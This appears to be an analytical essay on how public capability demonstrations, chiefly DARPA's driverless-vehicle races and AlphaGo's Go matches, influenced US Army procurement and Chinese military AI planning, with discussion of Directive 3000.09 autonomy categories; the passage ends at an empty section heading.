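# How Public Capability Demonstrations Shape Military Demand for Autonomous Systems

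## What a public demonstration is, and how a military comes to buy a system

A public demonstration is an event or release meant to show outsiders what a system can do. The audience may include investors, voters, rival governments and military officers with money to spend. Many of the best-known demonstrations of the past two decades have featured autonomous systems, which are machines that, once started, choose their own actions toward a goal. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Armed forces took an interest in both events, although neither involved a weapon.

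A military can express interest in a system without committing to buy it. Military demand is what an armed force asks for and pays for, and the evidence for it is in requirements, budgets, contracts and doctrine (a military's official account of how it intends to fight), not in speeches. A demonstration effect is a change in what others want, fund or build that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the demonstration. The effect is hard to establish because a purchase that follows a demonstration might have happened just as soon without it.

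### Demonstrations, tests, exercises and combat

Engineers run a test to learn something, so a failed test can be as useful as a successful one. Organizers stage a demonstration to persuade, and they usually wait until they expect it to work. The US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983–84, which tried to destroy a missile warhead in flight by colliding with it, served first as a test and then as a demonstration. The first three flights missed, and engineers learned which sensor and guidance faults they needed to repair. The fourth flight hit its target in June 1984, and the Pentagon made the result public. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats the program as a case of a government revealing a new capability for strategic effect.

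An exercise trains forces and rehearses plans, often with a foreign audience in mind. War on the Rocks groups China's large joint exercises around Taiwan with technology demonstrations as ways of influencing others. Combat is better evidence than a display because the enemy is trying to make the system fail, although both sides in a war choose which strikes to publicize. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, the quadcopters could adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio link to their pilots, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

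Organizers choose the conditions of a demonstration, and the audience can't see many of the important ones. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Army had heated the target for the successful fourth flight in 1984 and had it fly side-on, so that the interceptor's infrared sensor could find it more easily. The auditors also confirmed that early targets had carried explosives, so that a near miss would look like a hit to Soviet observers. The interceptor never came close enough to set them off, and the auditors found no sign that the deception affected the fourth flight.

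People offstage may also be helping the system. After a Tesla event in October 2024, Bloomberg reported that employees had remotely guided some of the actions of the company's humanoid robots among the guests. Audiences seldom learn how many rehearsals failed. A system that works half the time has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of at least one clean run in five attempts. One good video is therefore weak evidence of reliability, the property a soldier most needs to know about.

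### From interest to use

In the United States, a promising machine has to pass through several offices before troops can depend on it, and each office controls a different kind of permission or money.

Research money is the easiest to get. Congress approves it separately from money for finished equipment, and an agency such as DARPA can spend it on a prototype that no service has asked for. A large purchase normally needs a requirement, an official statement that a force needs a given capability. Officers who represent the eventual users draft the requirement and set the performance the system must reach. For about two decades, the Joint Staff reviewed major requirements through a slow process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. In August 2025, the Pentagon ordered that process closed and left the services to approve most of their own requirements.

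Next the service must find room in its budget. Planners start work on a budget roughly two years before the fiscal year it covers, and Congress then has to authorize and appropriate the money. A weapon with an approved requirement and its own continuing budget line is a program of record, and its funding continues each year unless somebody takes it away. Production usually starts at a low rate while ordinary troops try the system in operational tests, and rises if the results are good enough. Doctrine, tactics and training tend to come last.

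Real programs do not always follow this order. Maven Smart System, AI software for intelligence and targeting, became a program of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon began the underlying project in 2017, and units were using the software well before it became a program of record. The analysis recommends that the military use such software in training now, so that doctrine develops alongside it rather than years later.

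Most promising prototypes stall between research funding and a line in the procurement budget, a gap known in the trade as the valley of death. The research office's job ends once the prototype works. The office that would buy the system may have no requirement for it, and even if it writes one, a small company may not survive the wait for the next budget. Any new system also competes for funds with existing programs, which have defenders in the service and in Congress. A good demonstration can win a sponsor and some research money, but it leaves open who will repair the system, train its operators and supply its parts.

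The Pentagon is trying to shorten this path for uncrewed systems, but for now the older steps still apply. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for these systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*) described as a response to an acquisition system that lags behind technology. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations and gives officials until the end of December 2026 to confer with Congress about the command's powers over acquisition. If no legislation follows, the secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

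The administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). A request of that size is strong evidence of military demand, but Congress may not appropriate the full amount, and the funding may not produce working weapons.

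In China, a demonstration has to persuade different people. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission directs equipment planning, five-year plans set priorities, and state-owned conglomerates build most major weapons. The legislature approves a headline defense figure but does not publicly fight over individual programs. Outsiders therefore see few Chinese requirements or budget lines, and have to rely on tenders, military writings and the weapons shown in parades. As a result, a claim that an event changed Chinese purchasing usually rests on weaker evidence than the same claim about the United States.

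### Degrees of autonomy and Directive 3000.09

US policy classifies a weapon's autonomy by the human operator's role more than by the machine's technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). With a semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop"), such as some guided missiles, an operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages them. An operator-supervised weapon ("human on the loop") selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon ("human out of the loop") selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

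The same hardware can fall into more than one of these categories. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a human makes the final decision on each engagement, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in use under the Pentagon's definitions. Full autonomy is not new either. Just Security cites Israel's Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator's help in the early 1990s.

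The boundary can also become unclear during a mission. In an example from the same article, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Human judgment covered the formation, but the Pentagon's definitions leave unclear whether it still covers each tank that the drones then hunt down.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons but requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has deliberately kept this standard flexible, and it does not require manual control of each shot. A Defense Department official went further in a statement to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI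 Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text contains no such rule.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an adaptive enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. Demonstration conditions are close to the opposite of the realistic ones the directive describes, because the organizers pick the setting and nobody is fighting back.

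Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. The policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it again before fielding. A weapon must pass both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised ones, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and a law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

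The directive requires the first approval just before formal development, so a prototype built with research money can appear in public without having passed any senior review. The directive covers only weapons, so it never applies to a driverless supply truck, however autonomous the truck is. Deployment is risky when a force fields a system before tests show that it is reliable in its conditions of use, or with less human control than the force's own rules require. For weapons, the directive provides much of the standard for judging this.

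The directive's status in late 2026 is uncertain. On June 5 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new text had come to light by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The law requires it to tell the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress may know more than the public does. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that stresses human judgment but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

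### Why a demonstration might matter

Scholars have studied public demonstrations from the perspective of the state with something to show and that of the military that sees it. *Conceal or Reveal*, by Green and Long in *International Security*, takes the first perspective. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political advantage because rivals now respect its strength, but those rivals can start work on countermeasures. Hiding the capability preserves its wartime edge but gives up the political advantage. Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated, since exposure then puts less at stake, and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. A state should hide a unique capability that a rival could easily counter.

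*Correspondence*, a reply by Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), discusses another risk, that the technology will spread. For autonomous systems this may be the larger risk, because a rival that sees a feat accomplished at least learns that it is possible. Evan Montgomery's *Signals of Strength* (2020) connects capability demonstrations with perceptions of military power. Perception matters because a display can change someone's plans only if it changes somebody's estimate of what a machine, or its owner, can do.

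Green and Long's argument concerns governments with secrets and rivals, so it fits a stealth bomber better than a chatbot. A company that releases a model wants customers, and a research agency that holds a race wants engineers to enter it. Neither is weighing countermeasures in the way the theory assumes, and military demand may be an unplanned side effect.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, argues that a military that sees an innovation work will not necessarily adopt it. Whether it does depends on its adoption capacity, the money and organizational ability that adoption requires. Aircraft carriers are the classic example. After the Pacific war no navy could doubt their value, but only a handful ever operated a fleet of them, because the ships were expensive and flying from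 them required years of practice and a new kind of officer. An innovation that is cheap but disruptive should spread to young or flexible organizations before rich ones that are set in their ways.

On this view, two forces can watch the same display and respond quite differently. The theory is less useful for explaining timing, or why a force that can afford almost anything chooses one system over another. The United States can afford most of what it sees demonstrated. When it fails to adopt a system, the likely reasons are organizational, such as the lack of a formal requirement, a service's attachment to its pilots, or a budget that had already closed.

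### Four questions for every case

To separate a demonstration effect from a coincidence, the same four questions apply to each case from the desert race onward.

1. Did demand exist before the event? If a force had already written a requirement, or a legislature had already set a target, the demonstration can at most have brought the purchase forward or changed its form.
2. Do official documents name the event? A mention proves that somebody noticed. It does not prove influence, since officials like to cite a famous event in support of what they already wanted. Silence is weak evidence too, because requirements rarely give credit for an idea.
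3. What did the force buy or write afterward, and when? The budget calendar helps here. A large purchase within weeks of a display almost certainly draws on earlier plans, whereas a small research contract can follow quickly. A new budget line that the event inspired should take a year or two to appear.
4. What else could explain it? Wars, rivals' programs, falling prices and new leaders all move budgets. The $55 billion request of 2026 came while drones dominated the fighting in Ukraine and Iran was using them against American forces in the Persian Gulf. No staged display is needed to account for it.

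A demonstration's effect would be clearest if a military had no earlier requirement for the system, named the event in its planning papers, and opened a new budget line a year or two later, with no war or rival pushing it in the same direction. Weaker cases can still show some influence, most plausibly on when a military buys or which system it chooses from those it already had some interest in.

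## The DARPA desert races and the Army's driverless vehicles

Well before the first desert race, Congress set a goal for one-third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The goal was part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, which became law in October 2000. The act referred to "remotely controlled" technology, so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would have counted. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) cites the goal as a reason for holding the race. With the deadline so near, the agency's officials judged a prize the quickest and cheapest way to bring more people into the field.

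In 2003 the Army started Future Combat Systems, a program to replace its combat vehicles with a lighter family of crewed and uncrewed ones on a shared network. It expected many of the new vehicles to carry an autonomous navigation system. The Army therefore wanted driverless vehicles before the races took place, though the races could still have changed when it bought them or from whom.

### The races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

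DARPA thought too few research groups were working on ground autonomy and that their prototypes were too slow for military missions, which called for an average of at least 15 to 20 miles per hour. The agency offered $1 million for the best time under ten hours on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. It chose the course because the terrain resembled places where US forces operated in the Middle East. To attract newcomers, it barred federal organizations from entering and prohibited teams from spending federal money.

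DARPA received 106 applications and invited 25 teams to a qualifying event at a California speedway. Of the 21 that took part, eight completed the 1.4-mile obstacle course, but DARPA let 15 into the race. Two of those withdrew before the start on March 13, 2004. Sandstorm, a modified Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went farthest, covering 7.4 miles, about 5 percent of the route, before it left the track on a mountain switchback and caught on a berm. Another vehicle flipped at its first right-angle turn, and a third got tangled in wire less than half a mile from the start.

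Nobody won the prize, but DARPA, which was evaluating its own event, told Congress that it had been a success. The agency counted more than 450 television segments and 45 million hits on its websites, and within three weeks it received over 200 emails from people interested in the next race. Many of the entrants had never worked on autonomous vehicles or for the Pentagon. These are fair measures of recruitment, one of the agency's goals, but weak evidence of whether a vehicle could soon be useful to soldiers.

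The agency doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. There were 195 entrants, and five vehicles finished the 132-mile course in southern Nevada. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles per hour. The slowest finisher, an Oshkosh military truck called TerraMax, exceeded the ten-hour limit.

Much of the improvement was in perception. In 2004 many vehicles relied heavily on satellite navigation to follow a list of waypoints, and their sensors often mistook harmless things for obstacles. An earlier TerraMax repeatedly detected bushes near the road, backed up and tried again, and got no farther than mile 1.2.

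Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford used machine learning to reduce such false alarms. Stanley had five laser scanners on its roof, each measuring the height of a thin line of ground ahead. The software joined these lines into a map as the car moved, so a small error in the car's estimated position or tilt could make flat ground look like a step. The team therefore had the software give less weight to a height difference when more time had passed between the two measurements, and mark an obstacle only if the difference was too large for these errors to explain. The team tuned these settings by having a person drive the car through the desert while the program used the ground under the wheels as examples of safe terrain.

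The lasers could map the ground reliably to only about 25 meters, which limited the car's safe speed. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so a car traveling at 38 miles per hour (17 m/s) and decelerating at 5 m/s² needs about 29 meters to stop. Stanford used a camera to look beyond the lasers' range. The software sampled the color of ground that the lasers had just found drivable, then searched for similar ground farther ahead, updating the sample as the desert surface changed. If it found no clear road beyond the lasers' range, the car slowed down.

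Learning was not the only approach that worked. Carnegie Mellon relied more on detailed maps and advance route planning, and its two vehicles finished second and third, the faster only 11 minutes behind Stanley. Stanford had not entered in 2004, but teams that returned from that race, including Carnegie Mellon's, had another year and a half to test and improve their vehicles. The 2004 course also included a mountain climb within the first eight miles, while the hardest pass in 2005 came near the end. Comparing 7.4 miles in 2004 with 132 in 2005 therefore exaggerates the technical progress.

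In November 2007 DARPA held the Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California. Vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in six hours while obeying traffic laws and avoiding both one another and cars with human drivers. Eleven started and six finished, with Carnegie Mellon's in first place. DARPA presented the course as a supply mission in a city, but the vehicles spent it merging, parking and taking turns at intersections, as civilian cars do.

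### The Army cancels its own navigation system

While the teams raced, General Dynamics Robotic Systems was developing the Autonomous Navigation System (ANS) for the Army. Its sensors and software were supposed to let a vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier. The Army planned to install ANS on as many as 13 types of vehicle in Future Combat Systems, but it dropped most of them. It deferred a heavy armed robot in 2007 and canceled the crewed vehicles and two robotic carriers in 2009. It then proposed a new multipurpose robot, partly to counter roadside bombs, but canceled both the robot and ANS in 2011.

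According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), the Pentagon had tried several times, without success, to validate a requirement for a ground vehicle with this kind of autonomy. Commanders in the field had sent urgent requests for robots to deal with roadside bombs, but officials ranked those requests below other needs, partly because the sensors for finding bombs were immature. The Army expected the cancellation to free about $2.5 billion over fiscal years 2013 to 2017.

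By then, about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software for ANS were complete, and the contractor had demonstrated the system on nine different vehicles at moderate speeds. The unfinished software, for driving faster and following a soldier safely, was the hardest part. The system had not reached independent operational testing, so nobody knew how well it would work outside demonstrations that the contractor or the Army controlled.

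Before the decision, the Army asked a panel of robotics experts whether ANS was worth continuing. The panel (also called the Red Team, but unrelated to the racers) spent ten days comparing it with six other systems. These included Google's driverless car, which veterans of the races had built, and the Marine Corps' experimental Cargo-UGV, a truck that used Oshkosh's TerraMax technology. The panel concluded that the Army could not justify more spending on ANS, because it offered nothing unique in basic navigation and the Army had no requirement for it.

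The comparison was generous to the civilian car. The panel ran no field trials and used no test data. GAO noted that the commercial systems had driven almost entirely on paved roads, whereas ANS could drive off-road and had hardware designed to withstand shock and electromagnetic interference. The panel estimated that ANS would cost about $250,000 per system, against $150,000 for Google's. The races may have slightly reduced military demand by helping to produce a cheaper civilian car that made the Army's own system look less special, but the missing requirement was probably enough to end the program anyway.

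The Army came nowhere near the one-third goal by the 2015 deadline. It attributed the earlier cancellations to changed priorities, including those of the soldiers who would have used the vehicles. In 2004, DARPA had offered a technical explanation, saying that terrain, obstacles and weather make driving on the ground much harder than flying. But the difficulty of autonomy can't fully explain why the Army missed the goal, since Congress would have accepted remote control and the Army had never adopted the goal as its own.

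### Trucks that follow a leader

Driving is easier to automate when a robotic truck can follow one with a human driver. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan gave the Army a strong reason to take people out of supply convoys, and in 2017 it set up the Expedient Leader-Follower program to fit autonomy kits to Oshkosh trucks. By 2021 one Army transportation company had received 60 of the systems for testing.

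Reports conflict on what happened to Leader-Follower. In 2023 the Army was shutting the program down and turning its trucks back into ordinary ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*. But in December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, described the program as ongoing in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. Miller was probably using the old name for its successor, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Army ended its in-house development in 2023 and opened ATV-S as a competition for companies to do the same job, and it is still trying to buy trucks that can follow a leader.

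In December 2023 the Army signed agreements worth $14.8 million with three companies for four prototypes each (Higgins, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, 2023). By early 2025 only Carnegie Robotics and Forterra remained, and officials hoped to have trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027 (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*, 2025). Forterra, then called Robotic Research, had made the autonomy kits for the program the Army closed.

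Carnegie Robotics won the competition to provide the autonomy system for the Army's heavy logistics trucks and is due to supply prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. In June 2026 the Army invited only Carnegie Robotics to propose terms for a ten-year production contract, according to a copy of the notice in SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). The invitation is the firmest sign so far of Army demand for driverless supply trucks, though it is not yet a purchase. The company began in 2010 as a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon, whose teams had competed in all three DARPA races.

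### Combat vehicles and DARPA's return to the desert

Combat vehicles have to drive off-road, where civilian software was less helpful. C4ISRNet's *Army led hackathon awards cash to autonomous off road vehicle developers* (2022), which covered a contest with prizes of $15,000, called rough terrain the Army's "bigger problem." Software can rely on lanes and a predictable surface on a highway, but off-road it has to judge whether tall grass is hiding a ditch.

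The Army still tried civilian companies for its Robotic Combat Vehicle program, which aimed to send uncrewed vehicles on reconnaissance and other dangerous missions. In October 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began a 24-month, $49.9 million agreement with the self-driving truck company Kodiak, according to Robotics & Automation News' *US Army awards Kodiak Robotics $50 million contract for autonomous trucks*. Kodiak planned to adapt its existing software for the Army in the first year and put it on off-road vehicles only in the second, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award*.

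The Army canceled development of the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025, two senior officials confirmed in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. It wanted the money for other priorities, but it kept funding driverless vehicles. In August it asked industry for a cheaper vehicle. That month it also awarded about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to put commercial autonomy on light infantry vehicles, according to John's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (2025). Breaking Defense reported that the Army later let the three companies use any vehicle they liked and abandoned the autonomy software it had been developing in-house.

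DARPA returned to the off-road problem in 2021 with a program called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). It set out to produce software that could drive any vehicle with suitable sensors, at useful speeds and without GPS or a map of the route. The software predicts what lies beyond the terrain it can detect and drives more cautiously when its predictions are uncertain. Adapting it to new terrain takes about a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026).

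Soldiers took part in the program's last trials. In October 2025 Army engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November a cavalry unit sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle in California, which was a harder test than a race because the vehicles faced an opposing force. The published praise for the vehicles comes from DARPA's own announcement, and the agency gave no failure rates. By January 2026 DARPA had run the last of eight experiments and was closing the program.

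In June 2026, the Marine Corps gave Overland AI, a company started by members of a RACER team, a production contract for about a dozen autonomous vehicles (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). GeekWire reported that the contract is worth $19.7 million and that deliveries should begin in early 2027. The vehicles will initially carry supplies for a mobile weapon that shoots down drones. The money came through the Pentagon's research and engineering office, so the contract alone does not show that the Marines' budget will continue to fund the vehicles. The U.S. Army has also chosen Overland AI and three other companies for a project on clearing minefields and other obstacles, and a trial with a unit in early 2027 will help it decide on production.

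The Marines already had a less autonomous vehicle, a remotely operated missile carrier from Oshkosh. The company received more than $29 million to upgrade it with better obstacle avoidance and waypoint navigation, according to Roaten's *US marines to upgrade robotic launcher vehicle*. Oshkosh had entered TerraMax in the 2004 race, but that alone is weak evidence that the race led to the carrier.

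### The race veterans and the self-driving car

The races produced civilian results sooner than military ones. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Thrun and recruited engineers from rival teams, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning entry in 2007. It also hired Anthony Levandowski, whose team had built a self-balancing motorcycle for the desert races. Google's project became Waymo, which now runs robotaxis in several American cities. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, a driverless truck company, and Bryan Salesky, another member of the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Argo AI, a driverless car company.

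The races also produced a new sensor. David Hall's team, Digital Auto Drive, got stuck on a football-sized rock after six miles in the 2004 race. For the next race, Hall built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured the surroundings in every direction at once. His company, Velodyne, sold it to other teams, and five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried one. Google mounted the same kind of sensor on its early cars.

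Even on paved roads, turning a successful demonstration into a dependable service took a long time. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. Its competitor Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

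Robotaxis did bring military buyers back, for ordinary driving on bases. In May 2026, DIU and the Army announced a prize challenge worth up to $30 million to bring "consumer-proven" driverless technology to the Pentagon's more than 150,000 non-tactical vehicles (DIU, 2026). Successful companies can win follow-on purchases as well as prize money. DIU and the Army described the challenge as a response to the trend of civilians ordering robotaxis in cities from Phoenix to Atlanta, and mentioned DARPA's races only as the origin of the industry.

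Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that five teams have reached the testing stage at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood. At Fort Benning, people first drive the cars to map approved routes, which avoid the airfield and ammunition sites. The companies then test the self-driving systems with a safety driver on board before any car runs empty. This cautious approach suits the available evidence. A commercial robotaxi service has carried paying passengers for years, so it is much better proof of reliability than a race, but only for places that resemble city streets.

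### How much the races changed

Before the races, demand for driverless vehicles came mostly from Congress and from Army planners whose program later collapsed. Officials have credited the races, usually long afterward. In 2026 DARPA said that the promise of its Grand Challenge "is being fulfilled 20 years later". A DIU official said in 2023 that the races had inspired early work on technology that the private sector then matured and the Pentagon was now bringing back. Both offices exist to promote new technology, so they have reason to credit the races. GAO's account of the Army's navigation system doesn't mention them.

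The timing also counts against a direct effect. If the 2005 race had persuaded the Army to buy, new budget lines should have appeared by about 2007, when the Army was instead beginning to remove robots from Future Combat Systems. Later purchases have other plausible causes. Roadside bombs explain the interest in driverless convoys, and Overland AI's chief executive attributed current demand partly to uncrewed vehicles in Ukraine. Private investment and better machine learning also made the technology cheaper and more capable.

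The races failed as a route to procurement, partly because of their design. The winners received a check, but no office with a requirement was waiting to buy what they had built. DIU's 2026 challenge tries to avoid this problem by linking the prize to later contracts.

A more favorable reading is that the races built a workforce that became useful to the military two decades later. There is good evidence of this for the vans now being tested on Army bases. Paul Perrone, who founded Perrone Robotics, led a team in the 2005 and 2007 contests, and Edwin Olson, who co-founded Forterra's partner May Mobility, worked on MIT's car for the Urban Challenge. The supply trucks have a weaker link to the races, through Carnegie Robotics. Carnegie Mellon had been building autonomous vehicles since the 1980s and might well have produced such a company without any race.

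This reading is much weaker for vehicles that cross open country. The car industry hired many of the best people from the races to work on paved roads, where the Army needed the least help. DARPA had to fund off-road research again from 2021, through its RACER program. Overland AI and Field AI grew out of that funding and out of laboratories at the University of Washington and NASA. The Army is still cultivating university researchers for the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). The races probably brought forward the robotaxi and the driverless van on an Army base by some years, but the robots that Army engineers sent toward a minefield in 2025 owe more to RACER.

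## AlphaGo and Chinese military planning

In 2016 Chinese officers began to draw lessons from AlphaGo's victory at Go, which had no military content, unlike DARPA's races, which dealt with a job that armies needed done. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that a game, rather than a war, had influenced the military's thinking about AI.

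### The matches and how AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player typically has a couple of hundred legal moves per turn, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players, four games to one in Seoul. A stronger version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in three straight games in May 2017 at Wuzhen, in eastern China.

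AlphaGo chose its moves using two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The policy network assigned a probability to every legal move in a position. It had learned from the games of strong human players and then from games against itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. Before each turn, AlphaGo searched thousands of possible continuations, at every step following the move with the highest value of Q + cP/(1 + N). Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of times the move has been tried, and c controls how widely the search explores. The search therefore favored moves that look natural to a strong player at first, but the second term shrank each time a move was tried, so the search shifted to other moves if the results were poor. When time ran out,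 AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, and won. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, after which the program played badly for several turns. Lee's move should interest soldiers as much as AlphaGo's, because it disrupted the program's play even though Go hides no information from either player.

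### Why officers compared Go with war

Go lacks most of what makes command difficult. Both players see the whole board, whereas a commander must guess where much of the enemy's force is. Go players take turns under fixed rules, but in war both sides act at once and can bring in new weapons or allies. A game of Go also ends with an undisputed winner, so a program can score every game it plays.

The most important difference between Go and war is that a computer can simulate Go exactly. AlphaGo could practice against itself millions of times, and what it learned carried over to the match because the same rules applied. No simulator of war is that accurate, and a program trained on a faulty simulator may learn to exploit the faults.

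Chinese officers compared Go to war. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) quotes one commentary saying that "the board may be likened to the battlefield" and the player to a commander planning strategies. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since invading Vietnam in 1979. The PLA makes up for this partly by studying other countries' wars and partly by war-gaming. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* covers the role AI now has in that war-gaming. Because the PLA already used games to prepare for war, it had more reason than most organizations to take AlphaGo's success at Go seriously.

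The PLA's command culture also made the idea attractive. Senior commanders tend to keep decisions to themselves and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct a unit, which Kania links to distrust of subordinates. Software that gave sound advice at headquarters would let them rely less on junior officers. Because AlphaGo had found moves that no human had taught it, some strategists also hoped a similar program might find new ways to fight.

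Researchers soon moved on to games that resemble war more closely. *From Chess to Warfighting*, a Taiwanese study (Hsieh, 2021), describes how they built on AlphaGo to tackle real-time strategy games, in which players act simultaneously and cannot see everything the opponent does. Success in these games encouraged both the United States and China to try AI in computerized war games. Even these games have rules written by a programmer, so a win shows that the software can handle hidden information without showing that it can handle a war.

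### The evidence that AlphaGo influenced the PLA

The best evidence is a commentary that the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission published in August 2016, five months after Lee's defeat. The commission commands China's armed forces, and the department helps it plan and direct operations. The department cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's great potential in operational command, war-gaming and decision support, according to Kania's later paper for the Hoover Institution. The department also urged the PLA to move faster toward "intelligentized" command decision-making. Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for a stage of warfare in which AI is central to weapons and command. It follows "informatization," the stage built on networks and data.

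The commentary came from a senior department responsible for command, named the event, and linked it to a particular use. However, it was not a requirement, and it recommended big data and cloud computing as well as AI. Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission, had created the department only in January 2016, in a reorganization meant to help the services fight together, so it would have wanted a better command system with or without AlphaGo.

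Kania's reports of high-level seminars are the next best evidence. By early April 2016, less than three weeks after the last game in Seoul, the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match and its lessons for command. Kania writes in The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race* that the early conferences brought together people from the PLA's main academies and leading AI experts, one of them a major general. The American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019) relays a report in *The Economist* that a workshop at the Academy of Military Science concluded that AI could devise better tactics and stratagems than a human player.

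The meetings followed the match so quickly that it almost certainly prompted them. But a seminar costs almost nothing, and most attendees already worked on military computing. Some writers may have used the match only as a convenient opening. Sixth Tone's *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution*, a commentary from the week after Ke Jie's second loss, begins with AlphaGo before turning to defense. Kania wrote in late 2017 that the PLA still had no formal AI strategy and was at an early stage of speculation and experiment.

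### The "Sputnik moment"

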